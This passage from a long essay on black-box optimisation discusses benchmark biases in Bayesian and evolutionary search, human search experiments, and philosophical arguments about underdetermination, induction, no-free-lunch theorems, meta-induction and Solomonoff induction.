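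They also found evidence that methods succeed on problems with around 1,000 inputs because they search locally, not because their models fit the whole function well. However, the value of explicitly adding nearby candidates seems to depend on the method. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) removed this step from Hvarfner's method and saw no change in performance on the three problems they show, but removing it from a method based on Thompson sampling made performance worse.

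*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested even simpler models, which assume the function is linear. A linear model always sends the search to the boundary of the domain, because both its predictions and its uncertainty can increase towards the edge. The paper avoids this by first mapping the inputs onto a sphere, which leaves the model almost linear for most points when there are many inputs. With 1,000 evaluations, this model matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs. For the largest problem, 1,000 evaluations cannot determine even a linear function, which would require 6,393.

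The almost linear model succeeded even though it was generally less accurate than a Gaussian kernel at describing the whole function. The researchers tested this by fitting models to 400 points spread over the domain and predicting 100 others. When they instead used 400 points chosen during a search to predict the next 100, the models had similar accuracy. One possible explanation is that the search moves through small regions where the function is close to linear, but Doumont and colleagues regard the full explanation as an open question.

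Models with quite different assumptions can therefore perform equally well on the same problems, so a model's good performance does not show that its assumptions are true of the function. A search can also miss the optimum when its model is correct. Papenmeier and colleagues drew a function of only two inputs from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.025 and used the same process as the search's prior. After 100 evaluations, a search using expected improvement had searched locally and missed the maximum.

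### Assumptions hidden in the test problems

Test problems can favour a method for reasons its users haven't noticed. Papenmeier and colleagues examined the best points found on the 124-input car-design problem and classified about 93 inputs as secondary because most of these points set them to one end of their range. Replacing those inputs with random extreme values made the results only slightly worse, while doing the same to the other 31 made them much worse. A 180-input problem showed a similar pattern. An optimiser that uses a model with long length scales can quickly move the secondary inputs to the boundary, then use most of its evaluations on the rest. Success on such a problem is therefore weaker evidence that a method will work on functions in which all 124 inputs matter.

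Other test functions have their maximiser at the centre of the domain, so an algorithm that always evaluates the centre first would solve them in one evaluation, without learning anything from the outputs. In 2022, Jakub Kůdela showed that seven recently published evolutionary algorithms contained operations that pulled their candidate points towards the centre. The algorithms easily solved the usual test functions, but after Kůdela moved the optimum and added more difficult problems, only one of the seven consistently beat two long-established algorithms, and the worst was barely better than random search.

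Moving the optimum leaves the shape of the function unchanged, so a sharp fall in performance means the algorithm was relying on the optimum's location. In a 2023 follow-up study, Kůdela tested 90 evolutionary algorithms published between 1987 and 2022 and found a bias towards the centre of the search space in 47 of them. The rules these 47 algorithms used to generate new points acted as a strong implicit prior that the optimum was at the centre.

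The same issue can affect Bayesian optimisation. Papenmeier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the performance of some high-dimensional methods depended on where the optimum was. Hvarfner and colleagues noticed that a rival method had an advantage on one robot-control problem because its initial evaluations fell near the centre of the domain.

Rankings can also change with the shape of the function. Papenmeier and colleagues compared three methods on three standard functions with 100 inputs, and a different method came first on each. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont and colleagues found nearly the same ranking on each of six commonly used problems, but a different winner on each of three artificial functions. They consider the choice of test problems an important open question, and warn that researchers could select problems that favour their own method. They also found that new implementations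 of Hvarfner's method sometimes performed noticeably worse than the original, so an apparent difference between priors may be due to the code.

Experiments like these can show which assumptions suit the problems tried. Giroux and colleagues, for example, have good evidence that their language model provides useful information about tuning random forests. But applying such results to a new function still assumes that it resembles the ones tested, an assumption Wolpert and Macready warned about. Even the specially created image-recognition task was another tuning problem, about which a language model could be expected to contain general knowledge. Hvarfner and colleagues recommend assuming that just a few inputs matter, or that the function is a sum of simpler parts, only when prior knowledge supports the assumption.

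### How people search unknown functions

People also have to make assumptions about options they have not tried. In 2018, Charley Wu, Eric Schulz and colleagues reported three experiments in which 241 people in total searched for rewards by clicking on tiles. Each click showed a noisy reward, and nearby tiles tended to have similar rewards. The first experiment used a row of 30 tiles and allowed 5 or 10 clicks. The other two used an 11-by-11 grid and allowed 20 or 40 clicks, so participants could try at most a third of the 121 tiles. Some participants tried to collect the highest total reward and others tried to find the highest single reward, goals similar to minimising cumulative regret and simple regret respectively.

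The researchers compared models by how well they predicted choices not used to fit them. The most successful model combined a Gaussian process with the upper confidence bound rule, which favours tiles with a high predicted reward or high uncertainty. It predicted choices better than models that learned about each tile separately. This suggests that participants used the rewards they had seen to predict those of nearby tiles, and were drawn to tiles they were uncertain about.

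In the first two experiments, the researchers generated rewards with a length scale of one tile in rough environments and two tiles in smooth ones, which gives neighbouring tiles reward correlations of 0.61 and 0.88 respectively. The length scales that best explained people's choices were usually shorter than the true ones, so participants generalised less than the environments justified. In simulations, generalising too little was often safer than generalising too much, and sometimes even improved performance. A searcher who generalises too little keeps treating nearby tiles as uncertain, and so is less likely to dismiss a region after one poor result.

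The third experiment used real crop-yield data instead of generated rewards, and the same kind of model again predicted people's choices best. Nearby values were correlated in this data too, so the experiments do not show how well people would recognise an environment without such correlation.

In 2019, Schulz, Wu and colleagues used a similar task to compare 55 children aged 7 or 8, 55 children aged 9 to 11, and 50 adults. The children explored more than the adults but earned less. According to the fitted models, the children generalised less from one tile to its neighbours and were more attracted to uncertain tiles. There was no reliable difference in how randomly the groups chose. Children and adults who saw the same rewards could therefore search differently because they made different assumptions about the remaining tiles.

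## The parallel with theories underdetermined by evidence

Two people who have seen the same rewards can expect different things from the tiles they have not tried, just as two scientists with the same data can defend different theories. Philosophers have argued about the scientific case for over a century. They developed their arguments for questions about light, the motion of planets and the colour of emeralds, so some of those arguments apply to black-box functions better than others.

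### Curve fitting and "grue"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes curve fitting as an analogy for underdetermination, for the reason Jeffreys gave, that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points. The entry adds the caveat that nothing follows directly for most of science, because testing a fundamental hypothesis rarely amounts to drawing a curve through points. This caveat does not apply to black-box optimisation, where the unknown is a curve or surface and the evidence is a set of points on it.

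Nelson Goodman's mid-twentieth-century "new riddle of induction" is almost as close a match. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

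The bump construction does the same to a function. Let g be the straight-line function h plus the earlier bump of height 5 at 0.6. The two functions agree at every evaluated input, but h(0.6) = 0.72 and g(0.6) = 5.72.

Norton (2003) points out that this much was already known when Goodman wrote. Hume had observed that bread may stop nourishing us, and in 1874 W. S. Jevons collected numerical patterns that hold for a while and then fail. Goodman's new contribution was his answer to the obvious complaint that "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not. He defined "bleen" to apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to others if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would then have to define "green" as applying to things examined before t if they are grue, and to others if they are bleen. Each pair of words can be defined from the other by the same formulas,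 so the form of the definitions gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

We can build this symmetry for functions too. Suppose we re-score every output v at an input x between 0.55 and 0.65 as h(x) + g(x) − v, and leave all other outputs alone. At 0.6 the sum h + g is 6.44, so an output of 0.72 becomes 5.72 and vice versa. On the new scale, g is the plain function and h has the spike. Applying the formula again restores the old scale, and the five evaluations are the same on both scales.

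Norton replies that facts outside the definitions usually break the symmetry. Gems of one type generally share their colour, but they do not generally share grue-like properties. If every fact in science had a grue-like counterpart, Norton argues, we would have good reason to think that the ordinary and grue-like descriptions were of the same world in different words. This second argument does not apply to h and g, because one evaluation at 0.6 would distinguish them. Norton's first point does apply, because what a biologist knows about similar recipes giving similar cultures concerns the share of the dish that turns brown, not a re-scored version of it. But this knowledge is not in the five evaluations, so it enters the search as a restriction or a prior.

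### Do the no-free-lunch theorems formalise Goodman's riddle?

Several machine-learning researchers, including Wolpert, have linked the no-free-lunch theorems to Hume, who argued that experience cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past without already assuming that it will. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems formalise Goodman's riddle rather than Hume's argument.

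Lauc uses the version of the theorem for learning from examples. A learner sees the value of a function, 0 or 1, at some inputs and has to predict it at the rest. For every function C there is another, C′, that agrees with C at the inputs the learner has seen and takes the opposite value everywhere else. The learner gets the same data from C and C′ and makes the same predictions, so if 80% of them are right for C, only 20% are right for C′. Over all functions the average is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Lauc calls C the "green" function and C′ the "grue" one.

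This proof concerns prediction, and *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) notes that the theorems apply to optimisation but only to certain aspects of supervised learning, so we should check that the idea carries over. In the earlier four-input example, a searcher who had found zeros at inputs 1 and 2 was left with the functions 0000, 0010, 0001 and 0011. If we swap 0 and 1 at the two unseen inputs, 0000 becomes 0011 and 0010 becomes 0001, so the functions form two pairs. Whichever unseen input the searcher tries next, one function in each pair gives 1 and the other gives 0. With more than two possible values, no function has a single opposite, so Wolpert and Macready's counting argument has to replace the pairing.

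Lauc is right about Hume. The theorem's proof is a count of functions, and no step in it concerns whether an argument is circular. (The remark of Wolpert's that Lauc quotes mentions only "concerns about the legitimacy of inductive inference" that go back to Hume, which is loose enough to cover Goodman as well.)

The claim about Goodman is only half right, because his argument needs just one rival hypothesis that fits the data, while the theorem needs an average over all functions with equal weights. Lauc calls this the biggest difference between the two and tries to remove it by restating the riddle as an average over all possible languages, provided the set of languages is unrestricted or closed under permutation. But grue-like rivals also exist where that condition fails. The set of continuous functions on [0,1] is not closed under permutation, yet it contains both g and h, which fit the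 data equally well. Even among functions with Lipschitz constant 2, where the theorem also fails, the upper envelope fits all five points and peaks at 0.575 instead of 0.5.

The theorem combines Goodman's construction with a uniform distribution that Goodman would not have accepted. Goodman's solution favours "green" because people have a long record of making predictions with it and none with "grue". Goodman (1984) still held that a valid induction requires "right categorization", which an average over all languages leaves out.

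In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) raise a different doubt about the sceptical reading. They argue that the theorems presuppose purely data-driven algorithms, each with a built-in bias that needs justifying. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm doesn't fit that description, because it takes the Lipschitz constant L as an input and its certificate is conditional on L being correct.

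### Testing hypotheses in groups

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem argues that a physicist can never test a hypothesis by itself. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. According to Duhem, this result showed that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction was false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". Those assumptions included ones about the forces that act on the projectiles inside water. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, and contrasts both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

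With noise-free evaluations, the searcher can test a single hypothesis in isolation, as the watchmaker can. The wild curve with C = 1000 implies, without any auxiliary assumptions, that the output at 0.09 is 3.85. If the output is 0.308, that curve must be wrong.

Real searches are closer to Duhem's account. The highest single score in Kanda's search shows that one dish had a better recipe than the rest only if we trust that measurement, and the lower averages from repeated cultures suggest that noise had inflated it. The same difficulty affects tests of search methods. Bayesian optimisation failed in high dimensions because of the assumed length scales and the fitting software together, so the poor results alone could not identify the causes.

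Duhem has a second argument, which fits the optimiser much better. Even if an experiment could refute one of two physical hypotheses outright, the other could still be false. In geometry, refuting one of two contradictory statements proves the other, but two physical hypotheses rarely exhaust the possibilities. Light may be projectiles or waves, but Duhem asks, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Likewise, the sixth evaluation in the running example eliminated both wild curves but did not establish the straight lines, because other functions remained possible.

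A restriction on the possible functions can supply the complete list of candidates that Duhem thought physics lacked. If the searcher knew that only h and the two wild curves were possible, evaluating at 0.09 would identify the true function, since all three have different values there. This evaluation would be a crucial experiment of the kind Duhem considered impossible in physics.

### Rivals that fit all possible evidence

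Quine's thesis is stronger. Bergström's *Underdetermination of Physical Theory* collects Quine's formulations, including the claim that physical theories can be "logically incompatible and empirically equivalent". Two theories are empirically equivalent in Quine's broad sense if any observation that would count for or against one would count equally for or against the other. Quine also required that translating the terms of one theory not turn it into the other, since they would then be a single theory in two notations.

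In a standard example from Bas van Fraassen, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation could decide between the two versions. Quine did not think that every theory has such rivals. Bergström quotes a reply in which Quine limits the general conjecture of underdetermination to our total system of beliefs about the world.

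Black-box functions never have rivals of this sort. Two functions are different only if their outputs differ at some input, and the searcher can evaluate that input. The cells in Kanda's dishes have a hidden chemistry, and evidence might never settle which theory of it is right, but the search concerned only how brown the dishes turned. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports John Earman's view that underdetermination is more worrying for theories about unobservable things than for predictions about things we could observe but have not, and untried inputs are of the second kind.

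This leaves "transient" underdetermination, Larry Sklar's term for cases in which the evidence so far does not decide between rival theories but later evidence might. For a black-box function, the underdetermination is transient for each rival taken separately. The searcher can eliminate any false rival with one evaluation, but others will remain when the search stops.

What we count as all possible evaluations also matters, because a searcher can evaluate any input in [0,1] but can't evaluate them all. If the function is continuous, evaluating an infinite dense sequence of inputs determines it everywhere, including where its maximum is. If the function may jump at single inputs, an infinite sequence still misses most of the interval, and the maximum could be at any of the missed inputs.

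### What evaluations can refute, prove or settle only in the limit

The claim that x* is a maximiser means that f(x) ≤ f(x*) for every x in the domain. Once the searcher has evaluated x*, a single higher value refutes it, but lower values elsewhere prove it only if the searcher has evaluated every other point in the domain or a restriction on f rules out higher values at the remaining points.

Karl Popper made this asymmetry the centre of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. Popper concluded that scientists should look for the observations most likely to refute a theory. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm similarly evaluates the function where the upper envelope allows the highest value.

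Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s, makes finer distinctions. It classifies claims by whether some method is certain to prove a claim if it is true, or to refute it if it is false, after finitely many observations. If neither is possible, a method may still decide the claim in the limit, meaning that its answer changes only finitely often and ends up correct, although nobody can tell when the last change has happened.

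The table applies this to continuous functions on [0,1], for a searcher who has found a value of 0.8 at the input 0.5 and then evaluates a dense sequence of inputs. For the last row, we assume the two halves of the interval have different maxima.

| Claim | Provable if true? | Refutable if false? | If L = 2 is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function exceeds 0.9 somewhere | Yes | No | Both, unless the maximum is exactly 0.9 |
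| 0.5 is a maximiser | No | Yes | Refutable, but provable only in special cases |
| The simple regret of 0.5 is at most 0.05 | No | Yes | Both, unless the regret is exactly 0.05 |
| The left half has the higher maximum | No | No | Both |

For the second claim, the searcher can answer "yes" until a value above 0.8 appears and "no" from then on. This answer changes at most once and is eventually correct. For the last claim, the searcher can name whichever half contains the best value so far. If the left half has the higher maximum, the search will eventually find a value there that nothing on the right can match, and the answer will stop changing. It may change any number of times before then, and the searcher can never rule out a higher value in the other half. Methods that Neumaier calls asymptotically complete have the same limitation, because they reach the optimum but provide no way to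 tell that they have.

The third row shows that accepting a near-optimum does not help by itself. "No input is more than 0.05 better than this one" is still a claim about every input, and without a restriction on the function, a bump can always be high enough to make it false. With L = 2, the tolerance helps a great deal. When the true function was h, two further evaluations reduced the certificate for 0.5 to 0.045, which proves that its regret is within the 0.05 tolerance. Proving that the regret is exactly zero is usually impossible even with L = 2, because the envelope rises above 0.8 immediately beside 0.5 unless the function falls away from its peak as steeply as L allows.

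### How the searcher's position differs

A physicist wants a theory that is right about everything it covers, but a searcher needs only to find the peak and so need not choose between functions that share a maximiser. This helps greatly when the function on [0,1] is known to have a single peak, but hardly at all in the worst case for the convex and symmetric classes of functions that Krieg studied.

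The searcher also chooses the evidence. When a critic proposes the function g, with its bump at 0.6, the searcher can evaluate the objective at 0.6 to check whether the bump is there. A palaeontologist cannot choose to obtain a fossil from a particular year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports a dispute over whether underdetermination is therefore worse in the historical sciences than in the experimental ones. The searcher is in the experimenter's position, able to evaluate any point but only a limited number of them.

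Accepting a near-optimum resembles van Fraassen's proposal that science should aim for theories whose claims about observable things are all true, whether or not their other claims are true. Rival theories that agree on every observable claim do not undermine this more modest aim. Critics object that it still goes beyond the evidence, because a theory could fit every observation so far and fail on the next. Van Fraassen accepts this as a risk worth taking. The searcher faces only this risk, since everything unknown about a black-box function is observable, and settling for a near-optimum does not remove it.

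### Whether underdetermination is overstated

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that philosophers had greatly exaggerated the importance of empirically equivalent theories. Their first argument is that equivalence may not last. Better instruments change what scientists can observe, and the background assumptions scientists use to derive predictions also change, so experiments may later distinguish two theories that no experiment can distinguish today.

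A searcher can accept all of this, because the rivals of a proposed optimum were never equivalent. One reply to Laudan and Leplin is that a theory remains underdetermined as long as it has some rival at every moment, even if the rival changes. Whether scientific theories always have such rivals is disputed, but the bump construction guarantees them for unrestricted black-box functions.

Their second argument is stronger. Theories with identical observable consequences may not be equally well supported, because evidence can support a theory indirectly. If a general theory implies a hypothesis, evidence for the general theory also supports the hypothesis, but may not support its rival.

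One sentence of expert advice sped up Giroux and colleagues' search over a rat's motor cortex. The advice drew on experience from outside the search, so functions that agreed on every evaluation in the search could still differ in how well the total evidence supported them, as Laudan and Leplin say.

Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects to drawing dramatic conclusions from weak versions of the thesis. The claim that at least one other theory fits the evidence is weaker than the claim that the evidence supports all the alternatives equally. For unrestricted black-box functions, we can prove a claim between the two, that every unevaluated input maximises some function that fits the data. This does not imply equal support, which would require something like the uniform weights of the no-free-lunch theorems. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, similarly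 complains that the general thesis is little more than speculation based on an "impoverished account of induction".

These replies show that a searcher can have good reasons to prefer h to g, but not how strong that preference should be. They also do not provide a certificate, because a poorly supported function may still be the true one. Earman objected that Laudan and Leplin never specify a method of induction, and that without one we cannot tell how serious underdetermination is. The running example supports his objection, because under its Brownian priors the chance that the five evaluations had missed a value above 0.9 ranged from under 1% to over 95%, depending on σ.

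### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

In 1918 Albert Einstein remarked that many theoretical systems might in principle be equally justified, but that in practice a single one had always proved superior to the rest. Bergström doubts that practice could show this, because a theory may be better than every rival anyone has proposed without being better than every conceivable one.

Kyle Stanford used this gap to argue that today's best theories probably have well-supported rivals that nobody has yet conceived. As mechanics moved from Aristotle to Descartes, Newton and modern physics, the evidence available at each stage also supported later theories that nobody had yet thought of, and Stanford found the same pattern in other fields. His argument requires rivals to fit only the evidence so far, not all possible evidence, so in this respect it matches the optimiser's case better than Quine's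 thesis does.

Yet rivals to a proposed optimum are easy to conceive, since anyone can construct one by adding a bump away from the sampled points. A restriction can also account for all the rivals at once. With L = 2, the envelope bounds every function that fits the five points, including those nobody will think of, so the certificate of 0.15 does not depend on the searcher having thought of them.

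Stanford would dismiss some of these rivals. André Kukla had proposed generating a rival to any theory by supposing that the world obeys the theory whenever someone is looking and does something else otherwise. For Stanford, such inventions only repeat Descartes' worry about an all-powerful deceiver and create no special problem for science. A spike 1,000 high in an unevaluated gap looks similar, although, unlike Kukla's rival, it would show up as soon as someone evaluated the function there. The envelope is harder to dismiss because it peaks at 0.95, only slightly above the best value observed, and is no steeper than the searcher already considers possible.

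Stanford's problem also applies to the restriction or the prior itself. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that whatever a model leaves out does not widen its error bars, because it does not appear in the calculation. In Yarotsky's example, the Gaussian-kernel prior excluded the function with the bump that the search never found, rather than just giving it a low probability. Users of the 47 evolutionary algorithms that Kůdela found to be biased towards the centre may not have known that they were assuming anything about the optimum's location.

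The choice of inputs can also hide alternatives. As an example, Fauriat blames the failure of the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets on an analysis whose models gave too little weight to the temperature on launch day. Kanda's robot varied seven settings. If an eighth, which nobody thought to vary, matters more than any of them, the best recipe is not among the 200 million combinations. Even a certificate of zero regret would not reveal this, because it covers only the inputs in the domain.

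## What could justify the prior assumption

Any conclusion about where a maximum lies depends on a restriction or a prior, so a searcher needs some reason to adopt one. The obvious reason is experience; for example, someone might assume a Lipschitz constant of 2 because similar functions have never been steeper than that. David Hume challenged this kind of inference in 1739.

### Hume's argument

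The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out the argument as a dilemma. When we expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did, we rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish this principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change. Experience cannot establish it either. To argue that the principle will continue to hold because it has held so far is to assume it.

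Some philosophers think this circle is harmless because the principle is not among the argument's premises. The argument only uses the rule of induction to conclude that the rule is reliable. However, bad rules can pass the same test. Counter-induction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. It has usually failed, so by its own standard it will usually succeed from now on. Defenders of the circular argument reply that it was meant only as a consistency check for people who already trust induction. Such a check does not give a searcher enough reason to assume that L is 2.

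### Counting the possibilities

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) count the functions that fit a finite sample. Suppose a function's inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we have observed that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Each of the 16 remaining inputs can have any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. At any unseen input, exactly 19^15 of them take each possible value.

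Most people would guess the function f₁(x) = x. But

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. The added product is zero at the three observed inputs, like the polynomial that produced the wild curves in the running example.

| Input | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| f₂ | 9 | 4 | 8 | 18 | 11 | 10 |

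Ebtekar and colleagues are concerned with prediction and ask only for the value at 0. The two functions also have different maximisers, 18 for f₁ and 9 for f₂.

Family size is no reason to prefer f₁ to f₂, because f₁ belongs to the family ax + b and f₂ to the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b, each of which has 361 members. The second family looks rigged because we chose its first two terms to suit f₂. But the three observations fit both families equally well, so they give no reason to call one of them rigged.

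The same count applies to whole problems. Suppose we have seen a thousand complete functions of this kind, each from a different problem, and all were straight lines. The next problem could have any of 19^19 functions, and each comes next in equally many continuations of the series. Sterkenburg and Grünwald interpret the no-free-lunch theorems as a version of the first half of Hume's argument, which concerns pure reasoning. The count over whole problems also covers the second half, because it includes the past successes a searcher might appeal to, such as benchmark results.

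Evolution may have given us a reliable preference for simple functions, but selection helps with new inputs only if some functions were more common than others from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each of which computes one fixed function. Every day brings a new input, and a creature survives only if its output equals that input. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive the inputs 4, 8 and 11 will pass the next test, which is no better than chance.

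These counts establish that a preference for f₁ has to come from somewhere other than the data, including data about earlier problems. They do not make all the candidates equally credible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a uniform prior needs justification like any other.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own answer is that we can justify a method without justifying the assumptions a user feeds into it. Their examples come from machine learning. One method takes a list of classifiers, which are rules for sorting cases into two classes, and picks the rule with the fewest errors on a random sample. With N rules and n sampled cases, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

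√(ln N / 2n).

For 1,000 rules and 10,000 cases, this is 1.9 percentage points. A method that picks the rule with the most errors comes just as close to the worst rule on the list. This proves that the first method is more sensible, whatever the list contains. Whether the best rule is any good depends on which list the user chose.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not discuss optimisation, but a search that takes L as an input fits their account well. In the running example, this answer supports a conditional statement: if L is 2, every maximiser lies between 0.40 and 0.65, and the value at 0.5 is at most 0.15 below the maximum. It is therefore a provable mistake to accept L = 2 and still expect the maximum at 0.9.

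The weakness of this answer is that it is conditional. A theorem about what follows if L is 2 does not show whether L is 2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this. They expect the reasons for a model to rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and tracing these back soon leads beyond machine learning to Hume's general problem of induction. In their view, the no-free-lunch theorems therefore do not deepen that problem.

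### Following the methods that have succeeded

The philosopher Roger White hoped that counting possible worlds would favour induction, because a world in which induction fails seems to need a very special arrangement. Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, shows that the count favours no prediction rule over another. For example, any rule that predicts each symbol from the earlier ones gets at least eight predictions right on exactly 56 of the 1,024 sequences of ten 0s and 1s. This holds for both the rule that predicts the more common symbol so far and the rule that predicts the less common one.

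Schurz therefore argues that a certain form of induction, meta-induction, is the best we can do, and gives up trying to prove that induction is reliable. Meta-induction predicts a weighted average of other methods' predictions, with more weight on the methods that have predicted better so far. On the sequence 01010101…, for example, predicting the more common symbol so far fails every time (if the rule predicts 1 whenever there is a tie), and the opposite rule always succeeds. A meta-inductivist who can see both rules' predictions soon follows the second rule.

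In the long run, meta-induction does at least as well as the best method available to it in every possible world, including worlds with no stable pattern, so this guarantee does not assume that nature is uniform. Schurz then argues that because ordinary induction has been the most successful method so far, meta-induction justifies using it now. He holds that this appeal to past success is not circular, because meta-induction has already been justified without relying on experience.

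*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind with a short proof. A forecaster's loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each symbol that occurred, so a forecaster who always says 50% loses one bit per symbol. Suppose we mix eight forecasters, starting each with a weight of 1/8 and updating the weights by Bayes' rule. The mixture gives any whole sequence at least one eighth of the probability that the best forecaster gave it. It therefore loses at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits more than the best forecaster on any sequence, however long.

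### The dispute between Wolpert and Schurz

Wolpert accepts such theorems but denies that they solve Hume's problem. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, he points out that meta-induction does no better than guessing on average over all functions, or over all priors. Its advantage appears only in head-to-head comparisons, where it never does much worse than a rival method but may do much better. According to Wolpert, standard Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method for this advantage, because that theory judges methods by their expected success.

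Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that averaging over all priors brings back the uniform prior. For example, averaging over every possible probability that the next symbol is 1, from 0 to 1, gives 1/2 again. The uniform prior assigns zero probability to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction outperforms inferior methods, so an average under that prior cannot show the advantage.

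Wolpert also constructs a counterexample. One method tests two candidate methods on part of the data and uses the one that did better, while an "anti" method uses the one that did worse. Under some priors, the anti-method does better than random guessing and the first method does worse. Wolpert concludes that no method can be guaranteed to succeed whenever some method does. Schurz accepts the example but replies that the guarantee covers only accessible methods, and that a meta-inductivist who can see the anti-method's predictions can follow those too.

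Part of the exchange is a misunderstanding. Wolpert attributes to Schurz a prior under which all long-run frequencies of 1s are equally likely, and objects that this prior conflicts with statistical physics. Schurz replies that he never recommended it, and that it would describe degrees of belief, not physical frequencies.

Schurz has the stronger argument about averages, since an average over priors is no more neutral than an average over functions. Wolpert's practical objection is harder to answer. Scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so a guarantee about endless sequences of predictions provides little support for what they do. Schurz concedes that meta-induction can do slightly worse than the best method in the short run, which includes a search with five evaluations.

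Both philosophers are discussing prediction, in which every outcome is eventually observed. In a search, the searcher sees outputs only at the inputs they choose. Suppose one method predicts the values of the straight-line function h, and another predicts those of g, which has the bump of height 5 at 0.6. Both have been right about all five points, so if they started with equal weight, they still have equal weight. Their average prediction at 0.6 is 3.22, halfway between 0.72 and 5.72. Evaluating there would decide between these two methods, but even if the first method won, it would still be tied with methods that predict a bump somewhere else. Success on the five points therefore does not justify any claim about where the maximum lies.

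A searcher who faces many problems could instead record how well whole search methods have performed. Following the best of them would give results nearly as good, on average over a long series, as those of the best method available. Keeping complete records would require running every method on every problem, which multiplies the number of function evaluations. Such a policy might well favour methods that assume smooth functions. But the guarantee applies to the series as a whole, so it would still hold if the current function were g.

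### Preferring short descriptions

Another reason to prefer h to g is that h is simpler. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to make this precise using computer programs. Solomonoff induction extends the mixture of eight forecasters to a mixture of all possible programs. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. By the same proof as before, the mixture loses at most ℓ bits more than that program, so it eventually predicts any sequence that some program can generate.

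The theory is again about prediction, but we can apply its weights to the running example. Suppose the shortest program for h has 100 bits, and the one for g has 120 because it must also describe the bump. The weight of h is then 2^20 (about a million) times that of g. The five evaluations do not change this ratio, since both functions fit them. A searcher who accepted these weights could dismiss g and, for a similar reason, most other functions with a spike.

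However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. A program in one language will run in another if we add a translator, so the shortest programs for the same data in the two languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits. This number becomes negligible as the data accumulate, but Sterkenburg stresses that for any particular data set, we can make the difference as large as we like by our choice of languages.

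With five evaluations, the choice of language can decide the answer. A language with a command for joining points by straight lines favours h, whose maximiser is 0.5. One with a command for fitting polynomials favours the fourth-degree polynomial through the five points, which peaks at 0.803 near 0.525. One with g as a built-in command puts the maximiser near 0.6. The first two answers barely differ in practice, since the value at 0.5 is only 0.003 below the maximum if the polynomial is right. If g is right, the value at 0.5 is about 4.92 below the maximum. The data are too few to outweigh such differences between languages, because five outputs between 0 and 1, recorded to one decimal place, amount to only about 17 bits, less than the 20 bits that separated h from g.

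### Simplicity from where one stands

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute measure of simplicity and propose measuring instead how accessible something is, given all the information one already has. They call this existing information an "information vantage point". The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command, and someone who knows it by heart needs only the title. In the formal version, every program can read from a store q that contains all the available information, including the existing programming languages. This limits the freedom to choose a language, because a language with g built in gives g a short description only if such a language is already accessible.

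Their main theorem compares the Solomonoff mixture that has access to q with any rival predictor. Write M for the mixture, p for the rival's program and x for the observed data, and measure losses in bits as before. Then

loss of M on x − loss of p on x ≤ I(p : x) + a constant.

Here I(p : x) is roughly the number of bits that p would save in describing x for someone who already has q. The constant depends only on the choice of a reference computer. A rival can therefore do much better than the mixture only if its program already contains information about the data that is missing from q. A program that lists next year's sports results would contain such information, but nobody can write it now.

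In the example with 19 inputs, it is easy to write a predictor that settles on f₁ from f(4) = 4 alone. A predictor that settled on f₂ that early would need the other two observations built in. This is a reason to treat the two functions differently, even though they belong to equally small families.

Like Schurz, whose work inspired them, Ebtekar and colleagues offer a guarantee relative to other methods. They say one can be sure that no realistic alternative will do substantially better than the mixture, but not that the mixture will predict accurately. If everything in q is misleading about the next function, all accessible predictors may fail.

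### Sterkenburg's doubts about universal induction

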